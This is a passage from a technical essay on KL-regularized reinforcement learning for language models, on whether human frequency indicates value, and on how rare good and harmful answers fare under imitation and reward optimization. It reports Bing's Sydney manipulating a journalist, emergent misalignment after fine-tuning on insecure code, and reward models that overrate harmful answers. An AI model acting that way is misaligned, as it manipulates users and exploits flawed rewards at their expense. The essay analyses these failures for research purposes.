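The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, the four answers have probabilities of 27%, 25%, 47% and 0.1%. Compared with the usual penalty, this makes the excellent answer more common and the harmful one about a hundred times as common. The excellent answer's probability rises to 94% at β = 0.1 and to over 99% at β = 0.01.

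No answer's probability falls to zero, but the model still concentrates on the best answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the other answers' combined probability is at most β times their combined reference probability, divided by the reward gap between the best answer and the next best. Equally rewarded answers keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model, since they have the same denominator in the formula.

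Forward-KL training towards a fixed target is likelihood training on samples from that target. The reversed penalty includes a likelihood term on samples from the reference model, but the reward term averages over the model's own samples. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, unless the reward is constant, the combined gradient of the two terms does not match that of forward KL towards any fixed distribution. The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the choice of penalty determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

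True forward-KL training on a reward-tilted target is possible in the four-answer example because the sampling procedure above produces answers in the target proportions, and a model could learn from them by ordinary likelihood training. For long texts, the procedure would reject almost every draw. Some developers approximate it by generating many responses and fine-tuning on the high-scoring ones.

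### MARA: equal weight above a threshold

Since the target is the reference model multiplied by a function of the reward, a developer can cancel the influence of frequency by changing the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is the log of the ratio between a desired probability and the reference probability. This reward is positive for answers the reference model underproduces and negative for those it overproduces. The optimum is the desired distribution, but it is difficult to decide what that distribution should be.

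GX-Chen and colleagues propose equal probability for every answer that is good enough. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. It leaves rewards below the threshold unchanged and replaces the others:

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)], if r(y) ≥ τ

The added term is larger for rarer answers and exactly offsets their lower reference probability. With a threshold of 2 and β = 1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 2, while C's reward becomes 3.20. The target distribution is then 27% A, 37% B, 37% C and almost no D. With β = 0.25, B and C each get 49% of it.

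MARA assumes that frequency doesn't indicate which of the good answers is better. It also ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so an excellent answer gets no more weight than a good one. In the "1 or 2" test, the model learned in many MARA runs to give both numbers about equally often while still using the correct format.

The results on open-ended questions were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts, then tested it on creative questions. GRPO and RLOO, the two standard algorithms in the table, score each response relative to other responses to the same prompt.

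| Training | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA raised scores from a reward model not used in training and produced slightly more kinds of answer. But the standard errors for that count are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version's increase stands out from the noise, and only slightly. Neither version recovered the original model's semantic diversity. In drug design, MARA found a somewhat larger number of unique high-scoring molecules than a leading method (6,834 against 6,569 in one test), but they were not clearly more varied in structure.

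One objection to MARA is that it gives equal weight to texts, not ideas. If answer B has a hundred acceptable wordings and answer C has one, the model will give B 99% of the time. The ordinary reward-tilted distribution avoids this problem because splitting an answer into many wordings doesn't change its total probability.

Another objection is that MARA offers less protection against errors in the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that it in effect reduces the penalty for high-reward samples, which can include strange texts that a reward model overrates. If the reward model wrongly puts such a text above the threshold, the target gives it as much weight as any good answer. Training may still never reach that text, because the model learns only from its own samples.

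### FlowRL, DMPO and TMPO: matching the reward

Three other methods train toward a distribution in which an answer's probability rises with its reward. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a target proportional to exp(r/β), with no reference model. Under that target, equally rewarded answers would be equally likely, regardless of how often humans write them. But long solutions made training unstable, and the implemented version multiplies the target by the reference probability. Among correct solutions of the same length, the target therefore keeps the reference model's proportions, as it does in ordinary penalized training.

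A 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO, an older algorithm. Another language model rated its solutions nearly twice as varied as PPO's. These gains are not evidence for ignoring frequency, since FlowRL's target still includes it. They have also been hard to reproduce. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.2% for FlowRL and 42.5% for GRPO on the same six benchmarks, using a different model with 7 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues tested FlowRL on a small grid with four equally good regions and found that it put most of its probability on one of them, just as GRPO did.

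Li and colleagues object that FlowRL still minimizes reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, draws a group of answers from the current model and computes a target distribution over them proportional to exp(reward/temperature). It then adds a term to GRPO that moves the model's relative probabilities for these answers towards the target. The added term contains no reference probability, so using it assumes that frequency should not matter among the answers in the group.

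Frequency still determines how likely an answer is to enter the group. If a model produces answers in the same proportions as humans, a group of eight samples includes C 53% of the time, and it includes an answer with a share of one in a thousand less than 1% of the time. DMPO can raise the probability of a rare good answer only once the model has produced it.

Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each valid solution relative to one from a conventional solver and gave invalid solutions zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems presented as text and 43.1% on problems presented as images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Its average on mathematics was two percentage points higher than GRPO's. These scores measure the quality of solutions, so they are only indirect evidence of variety. DMPO's outputs had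 lower entropy than GRPO's, which Li and colleagues interpret as confident reasoning. The results also don't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction. DMPO replaces forward KL with a squared error for stability, and the added term used alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, almost the same as GRPO.

*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image generation. For each prompt, it generates 27 images that share some of their early steps, and computes a target within this set from the rewards alone. There is no KL penalty, which amounts to assuming that an image's frequency under the original model should not count once the image has a reward. On average, diversity was 9.1% higher than with the best existing methods. After training with rewards from a model of human preferences, the average distance between images for the same prompt was 0.252, compared with 0.214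 for the original model and 0.209 for a GRPO-based method. The preference score was also slightly higher. On a text-rendering task, TMPO was slightly less accurate than the GRPO-based method (93.5% against 94.0%).

Li, Zhu and their co-authors attribute the gain in diversity to the mode-covering property of forward KL. But TMPO trains on the model's own samples and scores each one by the log of the ratio of its target probability to its current probability. Go and colleagues derived the same form of reward for reverse KL, so the change of target may explain more of the gain than the direction of the KL does. The new target also depends entirely on the reward model, and the paper acknowledges that model's quality as a limitation. Because the objective has no reference model, an image that the reward model overrates gets a large share of the target probability even if the original model would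 almost never have produced it.

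## When is the frequency of a behaviour evidence of its value?

DMPO and TMPO leave the reference probability out of their targets, whereas penalized reward optimization keeps it in. Keeping it makes sense if people give good answers more often than bad ones, because an answer's frequency is then evidence of its quality. If frequency and quality are unrelated, it makes sense to leave the reference probability out. Whether they are related depends on why people give the answers they do.

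### The Luce or Boltzmann rule

Mathematical psychology has an exact version of the assumption that popularity reflects quality. In the 1950s Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a desirability, and that people choose an option with a probability equal to its share of the total. If desirability is the exponential of the option's value V divided by a noise level τ, the rule is:

P(y) = exp(V(y)/τ) / Σ_y′ exp(V(y′)/τ)

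Roboticists call this Boltzmann rationality. When τ is close to zero, people nearly always choose the best option, and when it is very large they choose almost at random. Taking logarithms gives a formula for value in terms of frequency:

V(y) = τ log P(y) + constant

In the four-answer example, A is 6.7 times as common as C, so the formula makes A worth 1.9τ more than C, but the raters rated C two points higher than A.

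| Answer | Share of people | Value relative to A, from frequency | Value relative to A, from raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (common, mediocre) | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B (good) | 30% | −0.7τ | +1 |
| C (rare, excellent) | 9% | −1.9τ | +2 |
| D (rare, harmful) | 1% | −4.1τ | −6 |

The two columns give only D the same rank, which is last. Changing τ cannot make the rankings match, because τ scales the differences without changing their order.

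One argument for the exponential form is that it requires few assumptions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. Many patterns of choice have the same average, and the one with the highest entropy is the Boltzmann distribution. The lower the average the person accepts, the higher τ is.

The Boltzmann model does not fit the frequencies of the four answers if people share the raters' values. With those values, the model matches the human mean score of 1.42 at a τ of about 6.2, where it predicts that people give A 25% of the time, B 30%, C 35% and D 10%. People actually give A 60% of the time, B 30%, C 9% and D 1%, so either they disagree with the raters or something other than value affects what they write.

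*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates the two conditions of Luce's theorem. In any pair, each option has some chance of being chosen, and the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Under these conditions, every option has a number α such that its share of choices is proportional to exp(α). The theorem doesn't establish that α measures how good the option is.

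Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues then drop the condition that every option has some chance of being chosen. In the resulting model, people first narrow the options to those that are best by some consistent preference, and α only breaks ties. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that α may reflect past experience and mental associations that are irrelevant to a rational assessment. If people chose among the four answers in this way, all four would be equally good, including D, because people sometimes give each of them.

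A more plausible model has both influences at once, as in a standard formula from econometrics that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also discuss:

log P(y) = V(y)/τ + α(y) + constant

If τ is 1 and the raters are right about A and C, α must multiply the odds in favour of A by 49. That is a large bias, but not an absurd one when A comes to mind immediately and C takes expertise. The formula also implies that a frequency ratio shows which answer is better only if it is larger than bias alone could produce. If bias can multiply the odds by up to 100, even the 60-to-1 ratio between A and D is too small.

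Frequency also depends on how many similar options there are. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. When other participants saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the original one, the Boltzmann rule predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. People seem to have chosen a side first and then a route.

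Applying the value formula to the second group would give a wrong answer. The routes on the right averaged about 20% each, so the left route would seem to be worth 0.7τ more than any of them, although the first group found the two sides about equally good. Only 37 people saw the extra routes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bobu and colleagues correct the rule by dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options surround it. For text, this would mean counting ideas instead of wordings, which requires deciding when two texts express the same idea.

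### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers value from behaviour by looking for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and finds behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem is hard because too many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes any behaviour optimal.

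Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the solutions down with the Boltzmann rule. They described each route ζ that a driver might take by a list of features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f(ζ). They then looked for a distribution over routes whose average features match those of the routes that drivers really took. Of all such distributions, they chose the one with the highest entropy:

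P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

The weights θ that satisfy the matching condition also maximize the likelihood of the recorded routes. To find them, the algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the recorded routes than in the model's, and lowers the weight of any that is less common. This is likelihood training, as with a language model, so it minimizes a forward KL from human behaviour. Here, however, the researchers treat the fitted log-probabilities as rewards.

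The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The drivers evidently cared about more than time, or at least behaved as if they did. The test measures how well the learned reward predicts routes, so accounting for a habit shared by all 25 drivers would improve the result as much as accounting for a good reason.

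If a model matches the average features of the drivers' routes, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the model's routes are on average exactly as good as the drivers', whatever the weights are. A model that copies frequencies therefore does as well as people without anyone having to know what they want. This guarantee does not extend to a planner that maximizes the inferred reward. With a separate feature for each of the four answers, the fitted model gives each answer as often as people do, but the inferred reward is highest for A, so a system that maximizes it will always give A.

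Whether the inference is right also depends on what people are choosing between. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Someone who chooses among whole routes takes each a third of the time, but someone who chooses one road at a time takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A researcher who applied the whole-route formula to the second person would wrongly conclude that the separate route was worth 0.7τ more than either of the others.

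Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, used inverse reinforcement learning to learn moral values from how people played a cooking game. The 300 participants, 190 White and 110 Latino Americans, could spend time passing onions to a disadvantaged partner. In the first round, Latino participants passed 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants passed 0.14. The reward function inferred from the Latino group's play assigned a higher value to an onion left for the partner, and it could be applied to kitchens outside the training data.

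In the second round, half of the participants played on the disadvantaged side with a computer-controlled partner who helped them. These participants then shared considerably more in the third round, while those without a helpful partner hardly changed. A model trained on the third round would have inferred that the helped participants had a stronger preference for altruism, although on most accounts their values had not changed in those few minutes. They may have been repaying a favour or following what now looked like the custom of the game.

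### Choices and wants

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* distinguishes two ways of doing this. In classical utility theory, choices follow from a person's preferences about pleasure or satisfaction, so a choice is evidence of those preferences, though it could be misleading. In revealed preference theory, choice comes first, and a preference ordering is only a formal way to represent it. People who consistently choose A therefore prefer A by definition, but this doesn't show whether A is good for them.

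Choices can be evidence of value because people know their own circumstances and bear many of the consequences. Someone who takes the same route to work for ten years has probably compared it with others. The inference is weaker when people have not made an active choice. Employers who enrol staff in a retirement plan automatically, with a right to opt out, get much higher participation than those who ask staff to sign up. Suppose 90% participate under automatic enrolment and 70% when everyone has to tick yes or no, which is close to what economists have observed. The value formula then puts joining the same plan ahead of not joining by 2.2τ in the first case and 0.8τ in the second.

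Weakness of will is harder for the formula to accommodate, because the person does actively choose. Someone who wants to stop smoking but smokes on 19 days out of 20 would appear to value smoking 2.9τ more than abstaining. Another year of observations would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate, because the error is systematic. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward and misses a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In these simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. An observer who knew how the person erred could sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person.

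People also cannot choose an option they have never thought of. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies observers who are wrong about which options a person had. Some of these mistakes make no difference on average, but in the worst case the observer infers the opposite of the true reward. An observer can make this kind of mistake in the four-answer example too. Suppose only 12% of people know of answer C and 9% of all people give it, so three quarters of those who know of C choose it. If the other quarter divide among A, B and D in the usual proportions, the formula makes C worth 1.5τ more than A when applied to the informed group alone, but 1.9τ less when applied to the whole population.

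This objection is especially serious for written answers, because the writer has to come up with the options, whereas a shopper can see most of what is on the shelf.

### Independent errors and copying

Popularity can also be informative because many people's errors may cancel out. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants guess the majority colour in an urn of ten balls, six of one colour and four of the other. Each draw shows the majority colour with probability 60%. If 101 people each guess from one draw of their own, the majority of guesses is right about 98% of the time.

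That calculation requires that people guess independently and are right more often than not. If each person were right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 would be wrong 98% of the time. If the raters are right, the four-answer example resembles this second case, because only 9% of people give the best answer. A larger sample would only establish A's lead more firmly. Even when the conditions hold, the result supports choosing the most popular answer, but not treating its 60% share as a measure of how much better it is. That share depends on how informative a draw is, and would be the same for a prize of one dollar or a million.

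Copying makes people's choices less independent. Suppose people guess the urn's colour one after another, each seeing their own draw and all earlier guesses, and go with their own draw when the evidence is balanced. Once one colour is two guesses ahead, the next person should follow it whatever colour they draw, and so should everyone afterwards. The crowd ends up on the wrong colour in 31% of cases (0.16 out of 0.16 + 0.36). Even if a million people then agree, their agreement contains no more information than two draws.

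Imitation helped in the experiment. Groups of eight guessed over twenty rounds, and each person got a new draw every round. Participants who saw one another's draws and guesses did better than those who saw only the draws, although the guesses added no new information about the urn. Participants imitated mostly when the draws were nearly balanced, and may have benefited from other people's ability to add up the evidence. Seeing others' guesses also helped participants who could see no draws but their own.

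Groups of eight did better than groups of four when participants could see all the draws, but not when they could see only their own draws and one another's guesses. Copying can therefore make the average person more accurate while making the number of people who agree less informative. Some earlier experiments that Agranov and colleagues review had worse outcomes, including one in which participants would have done better to ignore other people's choices. Much web text repeats earlier web text, so the number of times a sentence appears is not a count of the people who independently reached that opinion.

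### Surviving customs and purposeful text

A custom may be common because alternatives failed and people abandoned them. This argument can be put in the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann rule. If a fraction s of the people who follow a practice keep it from one year to the next, its share after t years is proportional to its initial share times sᵗ, so:

log share = log initial share + t log s + constant

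Suppose A and C start out equally common, and each year 99% of A's users keep it compared with 95% of C's. After 46 years, A is 6.7 times as common, as in the example. Its popularity is then the result of a long trial, even if nobody can explain why it works. This argument is strong for traditional ways of preparing a poisonous plant, where failures are quick and visible. It is weaker for advice on a website, since the writer seldom learns what happened to the reader. A practice also spreads in this way if people keep it for other reasons, which could include a penalty for abandoning it. C may also be rare only because it is new.

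Another defence of frequency is that it excludes the nonsense that makes up nearly all possible strings of tokens, since no one would write it. People write to explain, persuade, entertain or help, and their text reflects those aims. A reward model then only has to correct a distribution that is already sensible, and the reference model keeps the output away from strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

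The argument is convincing for large differences in frequency. The odds between an ordinary sentence and a string of random tokens are so large that no plausible bias could account for them. The odds between A and C are only 6.7 to 1. People also aim to sell things and deceive others, and fraudulent text is often fluent.

The human distribution gives more weight to people who write more. If those who favour answer A post three times as often as everyone else, A can make up 60% of the answers when only a third of people favour it. People who don't write in public have no weight, and neither do people whose writing a developer filtered out. So even if every writer chose wisely, the share of each answer would not measure what people in general think is best.

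### From "is" to "ought"

The philosophical objection to all these inferences is that no fact about what people do entails a conclusion about what they ought to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, attribute this point to David Hume and apply it to inferring a person's own reward function from their behaviour. Even if we knew exactly what people want, we would need a further step to conclude what is good. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for largely adopting, without considering alternatives, the assumption that behaviour reveals values.

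The frequency of a behaviour cannot prove its value, but it can be evidence of value given an assumption that links the two, such as the Boltzmann rule that people choose higher-value actions exponentially more often. A doctor similarly relies on an assumption about what causes rashes when inferring an illness from a rash. Counting behaviours is not enough to justify the assumption. A program can check whether common answers to mathematics problems tend to be correct, but any such check on advice about how to live relies on someone's judgement of what good advice is.

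Armstrong and Mindermann show how much depends on the added assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. Even an observer who knew exactly how the person would act in every situation couldn't recover the reward function, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

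Three extreme explanations fit everything that a person does:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and is perfectly irrational.

The shares of the four answers also fit several accounts of what people value. People might think A is best and choose with some noise, think C is best but find A much easier to produce, or think A is worst and reliably choose against their own judgement. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, since all three groups would keep giving 60/30/9/1.

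Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The extreme explanations do well on this measure because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. For any sensible explanation, reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also gives another explanation of almost the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

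The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the extreme ones has less support. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, and argue for it partly on the grounds that human biases are so detailed. A sensible account would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Critics reply that a detailed explanation can still be the shortest, because human wants and biases cause the behaviour, and describing them may be the most compact way to generate it. They add that the same argument would count against the laws of physics, since one can always replace them with a list of everything that happens. This reply weakens the conjecture but does not rule out the explanation with reversed signs, which is only slightly longer than the sensible one.

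Another reply is that people infer one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with a lot of data, will be enough to infer what people want. One project they cite starts by assuming a person is nearly rational, then adjusts the planner to fit systematic errors.

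A model that only predicts behaviour doesn't need to separate what people want from the errors they make. Likelihood training can match the 60/30/9/1 split under any of the explanations. A developer who wants a system to give better answers than people do needs that separation, because the system must depart from human behaviour where people are mistaken and only there.

### Reward models count judgements

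Developers who use RLHF supply the missing assumption by asking people which answer is better. The logistic formula that they fit to the replies is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Luce rule for two options. If n out of N raters prefer C to A, the score difference d that maximizes the likelihood of their choices satisfies:

σ(d) = n/N, so d = log [n / (N − n)]

When 88 out of 100 raters prefer C, the difference in score is log(88/12), or 2.0. This is a log ratio of frequencies, like the 1.9τ in favour of A, but it counts the people who preferred an answer instead of those who gave it. Few pairs have a hundred raters, so a reward model pools similar comparisons, much as a language model pools similar contexts. With many answers, the fit makes each answer's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, this gives the same ranking as the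 Borda count, a voting rule.

The dispute between likelihood training and reward optimization is partly about which frequency to use. If the Boltzmann rule holds for what people write, the reward-tilted distribution is proportional to exp(V/τ + r/β). The exponent adds an estimate of value based on what people write, V/τ, to one based on their judgements, r/β.

A count of judgements has some of the same weaknesses as a count of behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes a hidden reward in the rater's mind and a fixed level of noise in how raters act on it. It proposes varying the noise level between comparisons, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. Raters may, for instance, prefer text just because it is familiar. The fixed noise level also makes the size of a score hard to interpret. If 80% of raters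 are careful and all prefer C to A, while the other 20% choose at random, C wins 90% of comparisons and scores 2.2 points more than A. The gap would be the same whether C were slightly better than A or life-saving, because it depends only on how many raters were careless.

Preferring something is also different from valuing it. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Only 21% of the papers explained what they meant by values, and 82% used people's preferences in place of their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring preferences or values from behaviour will require modelling human limitations as more than random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the concept of preference varies between the disciplines that use it, including moral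 philosophy and decision theory.

### Conduct and judgement as evidence

People's judgements are better evidence of value than their behaviour when they can recognize a good answer more easily than they can produce one. A rater who would never have thought of C can still see that it is better than A when shown both. Comparing answers also removes two of the biases in written answers, which favour whatever comes to mind easily and whatever takes little effort to write. Judgements are also better evidence when people fail to do what they endorse. For example, a smoker who wants to stop would tell a friend not to start, and it would be strange to train an adviser to imitate the smoker's habit rather than give that advice.

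Behaviour is better evidence of value than stated judgements are when those judgements have no consequences for the people making them. For example, people can say they would pay more for ethically produced food without having to do so, whereas sales records show what they actually paid. Many ratings are also hurried, and labelers seldom learn whether the advice they preferred works. Some people know what they want but can't put it into words.

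Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured this last problem. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. The copy with the choices predicted 74% of the person's later decisions, compared with 71% for the copy with the instructions. As few as two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. People's difficulty in writing seems to explain most of the gap, because instructions written by an AI led to about the same accuracy as the choices did.

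Participants varied considerably around the average. Choices were the better guide for about half of them, instructions for a quarter, and the two were equally good for the rest. Participants could not tell which group they belonged to. When asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the more accurate one about as often as they would have by chance.

This experiment uses later choices as the correct answer, so it can't show whether the choices were wise. The advantage of past choices was greatest for people who often departed from standard decision theory in a way named after the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, a person prefers a certain prize to a larger but uncertain one, then switches when the chances of both shrink by the same factor. An agent that learns from such a person's choices may reproduce the switch and be scored as accurate. People dispute whether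 the switch is an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. For those who changed their minds, even a complete record of their past choices would not show whether an agent should follow their earlier or later opinion.

Pretraining text doesn't fit well on either side of this comparison. When 60% of people write answer A, they are recommending something, usually to a stranger, and may never have done it themselves. Their answers are conduct in the sense that nobody asked them to rate anything. But a purchase or a commute is informative because the person choosing has to live with the result, and these writers don't. Their answers also lack the main advantage of a rating, since most of the writers never saw answer C. Text in which people report what they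 tried and how it turned out is closer to informative conduct, and reviews that compare several options are closer to ratings.

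## What does each objective do with rare behaviour, good and bad?

People give the excellent answer C 9% of the time and the harmful answer D 1% of the time. Both are tail behaviour, meaning responses that people rarely give, and rarity alone does not show which is good. Likelihood training pushes the model to give each answer as often as people do. Reward optimization raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its score, so the result depends on whether the scores are right.

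### Rare behaviour under imitation

Forward KL is infinite for a model that never gives D, so a perfectly trained model gives it 1% of the time. Someone who gives harmful advice in one conversation in a hundred affects few people, but a popular model holds far more conversations than any person. If people do something once in a million responses, a model that matches them does it about 1,000 times per billion.

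Real models are unlikely to match rare behaviour this closely, because the objective puts very little weight on it. Suppose a model does the one-in-a-million thing once in ten thousand responses and is otherwise perfect. Its forward KL from the human distribution is less than 0.0001, even though the behaviour occurs 100,000 times in a billion responses. A model that does it only once in a billion responses has an even smaller forward KL, about 0.000006. The infinite penalty at zero makes the model keep some probability on everything people do, but has little influence on how much.

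Finite models tend to put too much probability on the tail as a whole. The function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities cannot return exactly zero, so each of roughly 50,000 tokens keeps some probability at every step, including those that make no sense there. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3%. In a text of 500 tokens, the model would pick 15 of them on average, and the chance of picking none is below one in a million. A single one can derail the rest into text that no person would write, because the model computes every later token from what is already there. Yet if the other probabilities are in the right proportions, this mistake adds only about 0.03 per token to forward KL.

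Developers usually correct the problem when they generate text. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 90% or 95%. In *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) argue that training should capture everything in the data, while generation should pick out the good part, and they prefer reverse KL for generation. A truncated model has a finite reverse KL from the original model because it never produces anything that the original could not.

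Truncation discards whatever is rare, whether or not it is bad. If a developer could apply it to the four answers directly, a 95% threshold would remove D and keep C. A 90% threshold would remove C as well, because A and B together would be enough to reach 90%.

Ji and colleagues' own method adjusts the model's distribution until generated text matches human text on measures such as repetition and coherence. The adjusted distribution has the same form as the reward-tilted distribution, with these measures in place of the reward. They prove that its log loss on human text is lower than the original model's by exactly the reverse KL between the two distributions. Because this tilt makes text more like what people write, it removes nonsense without removing D.

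### Human vices

The human distribution contains vices as well as skills, and a model can learn both by imitation. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney) picked fights with users, became defensive and tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. It could have learned this behaviour from human writing, plenty of which contains jealousy and spite. A faulty reward can't be the cause, because its training apparently consisted of pretraining and SFT, with no reinforcement learning.

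Such behaviour can be rare overall but likely in a particular conversation. If only one in ten thousand replies across all text is spiteful, spiteful replies may still be common during quarrels, and a model that has learned the proportions for each context will reproduce this. But other chatbots of the period learned from similar text and behaved much better than Sydney, so imitation explains where Sydney's behaviour could have come from, but not why it was so frequent.

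Fine-tuning can also make a rare bad behaviour common, even when all the training is likelihood training and none of it rewards malice. In the experiments that introduced the term "emergent misalignment", researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. One possible explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating. Suppose malicious authors wrote 1% of the pretraining text and are ten times as likely as others to write flawed code. If the model attributes all the examples to one author, two of them raise the odds that the author is malicious from 1 in 99 to about even, and four raise them to about 100 to 1.

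### Filtering the data

Developers can respond by changing the data. If they remove every instance of D, a model trained perfectly with forward KL produces only A, B and C, in the proportions 61/30/9. They can also add good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the amount of pretraining text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. The experiment supports choosing the data carefully, although it concerns descriptions of AI, which are a small part of what a model learns from people.

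Filters have to be very accurate to prevent harm at scale. A filter that catches 99% of D answers still leaves about one D answer in ten thousand, or 100,000 in a billion. Some harmful data may be impossible to recognize by reading it. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with the emergent misalignment researcher Owain Evans, describes a case in which the training data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

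A filter can remove good rare behaviour too. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers institutions, such as hospitals, that repeatedly train models on generated data and keep only the samples that resemble their own records. A hospital that has seen few cases of some condition will tend to discard realistic examples of it. Using a simplified model based on bell curves, Qiao and colleagues prove that if selection always favours samples near one ideal, variety shrinks towards zero over many rounds, even when the original data stay in the training set. They reduced the loss of variety by combining reference data from several institutions without sharing the records themselves.

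Filtering human text once is much less severe than repeatedly filtering generated text, but a filter built from familiar examples can still wrongly reject a good but unfamiliar answer, and C is unfamiliar to most people. Even a perfect filter for harm leaves C at about 9%. To raise that figure, a developer has to select for quality, either in the data or through a reward.

### Rare answers under reward optimization

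Reward optimization is very effective against a harm that raters recognize. A model that gives the four answers in human proportions gives D 10 million times in a billion responses. The reward-tilted distribution reduces this to about 12,000 at β = 1 and about 8 at β = 0.5, while C becomes several times as common. No realistic filter would both reduce D and increase C this much.

These figures depend on raters giving D a score of −5. Raters would score D higher if it were dangerous medical advice that read like an expert's and they did not notice the danger. The table gives D's share of the target if raters give it the correct score of −5, the same score as C (3), or one point more than C (4).

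| Score that raters give D | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (harm recognized) | 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 3 (same as C) | 3% | 9% | 10% |
| 4 (better than C) | 9% | 85% | over 99.9% |

D's one-point advantage over C means raters prefer D in 73% of comparisons. If D's true value is still −5, the average true value of the responses at β = 1 is 1.41, about the same as the 1.42 for human proportions, so the benefit of C is lost. At β = 0.25, which optimizes the score more strongly, the average falls to −3.8, much worse than that of the people the model learned from.

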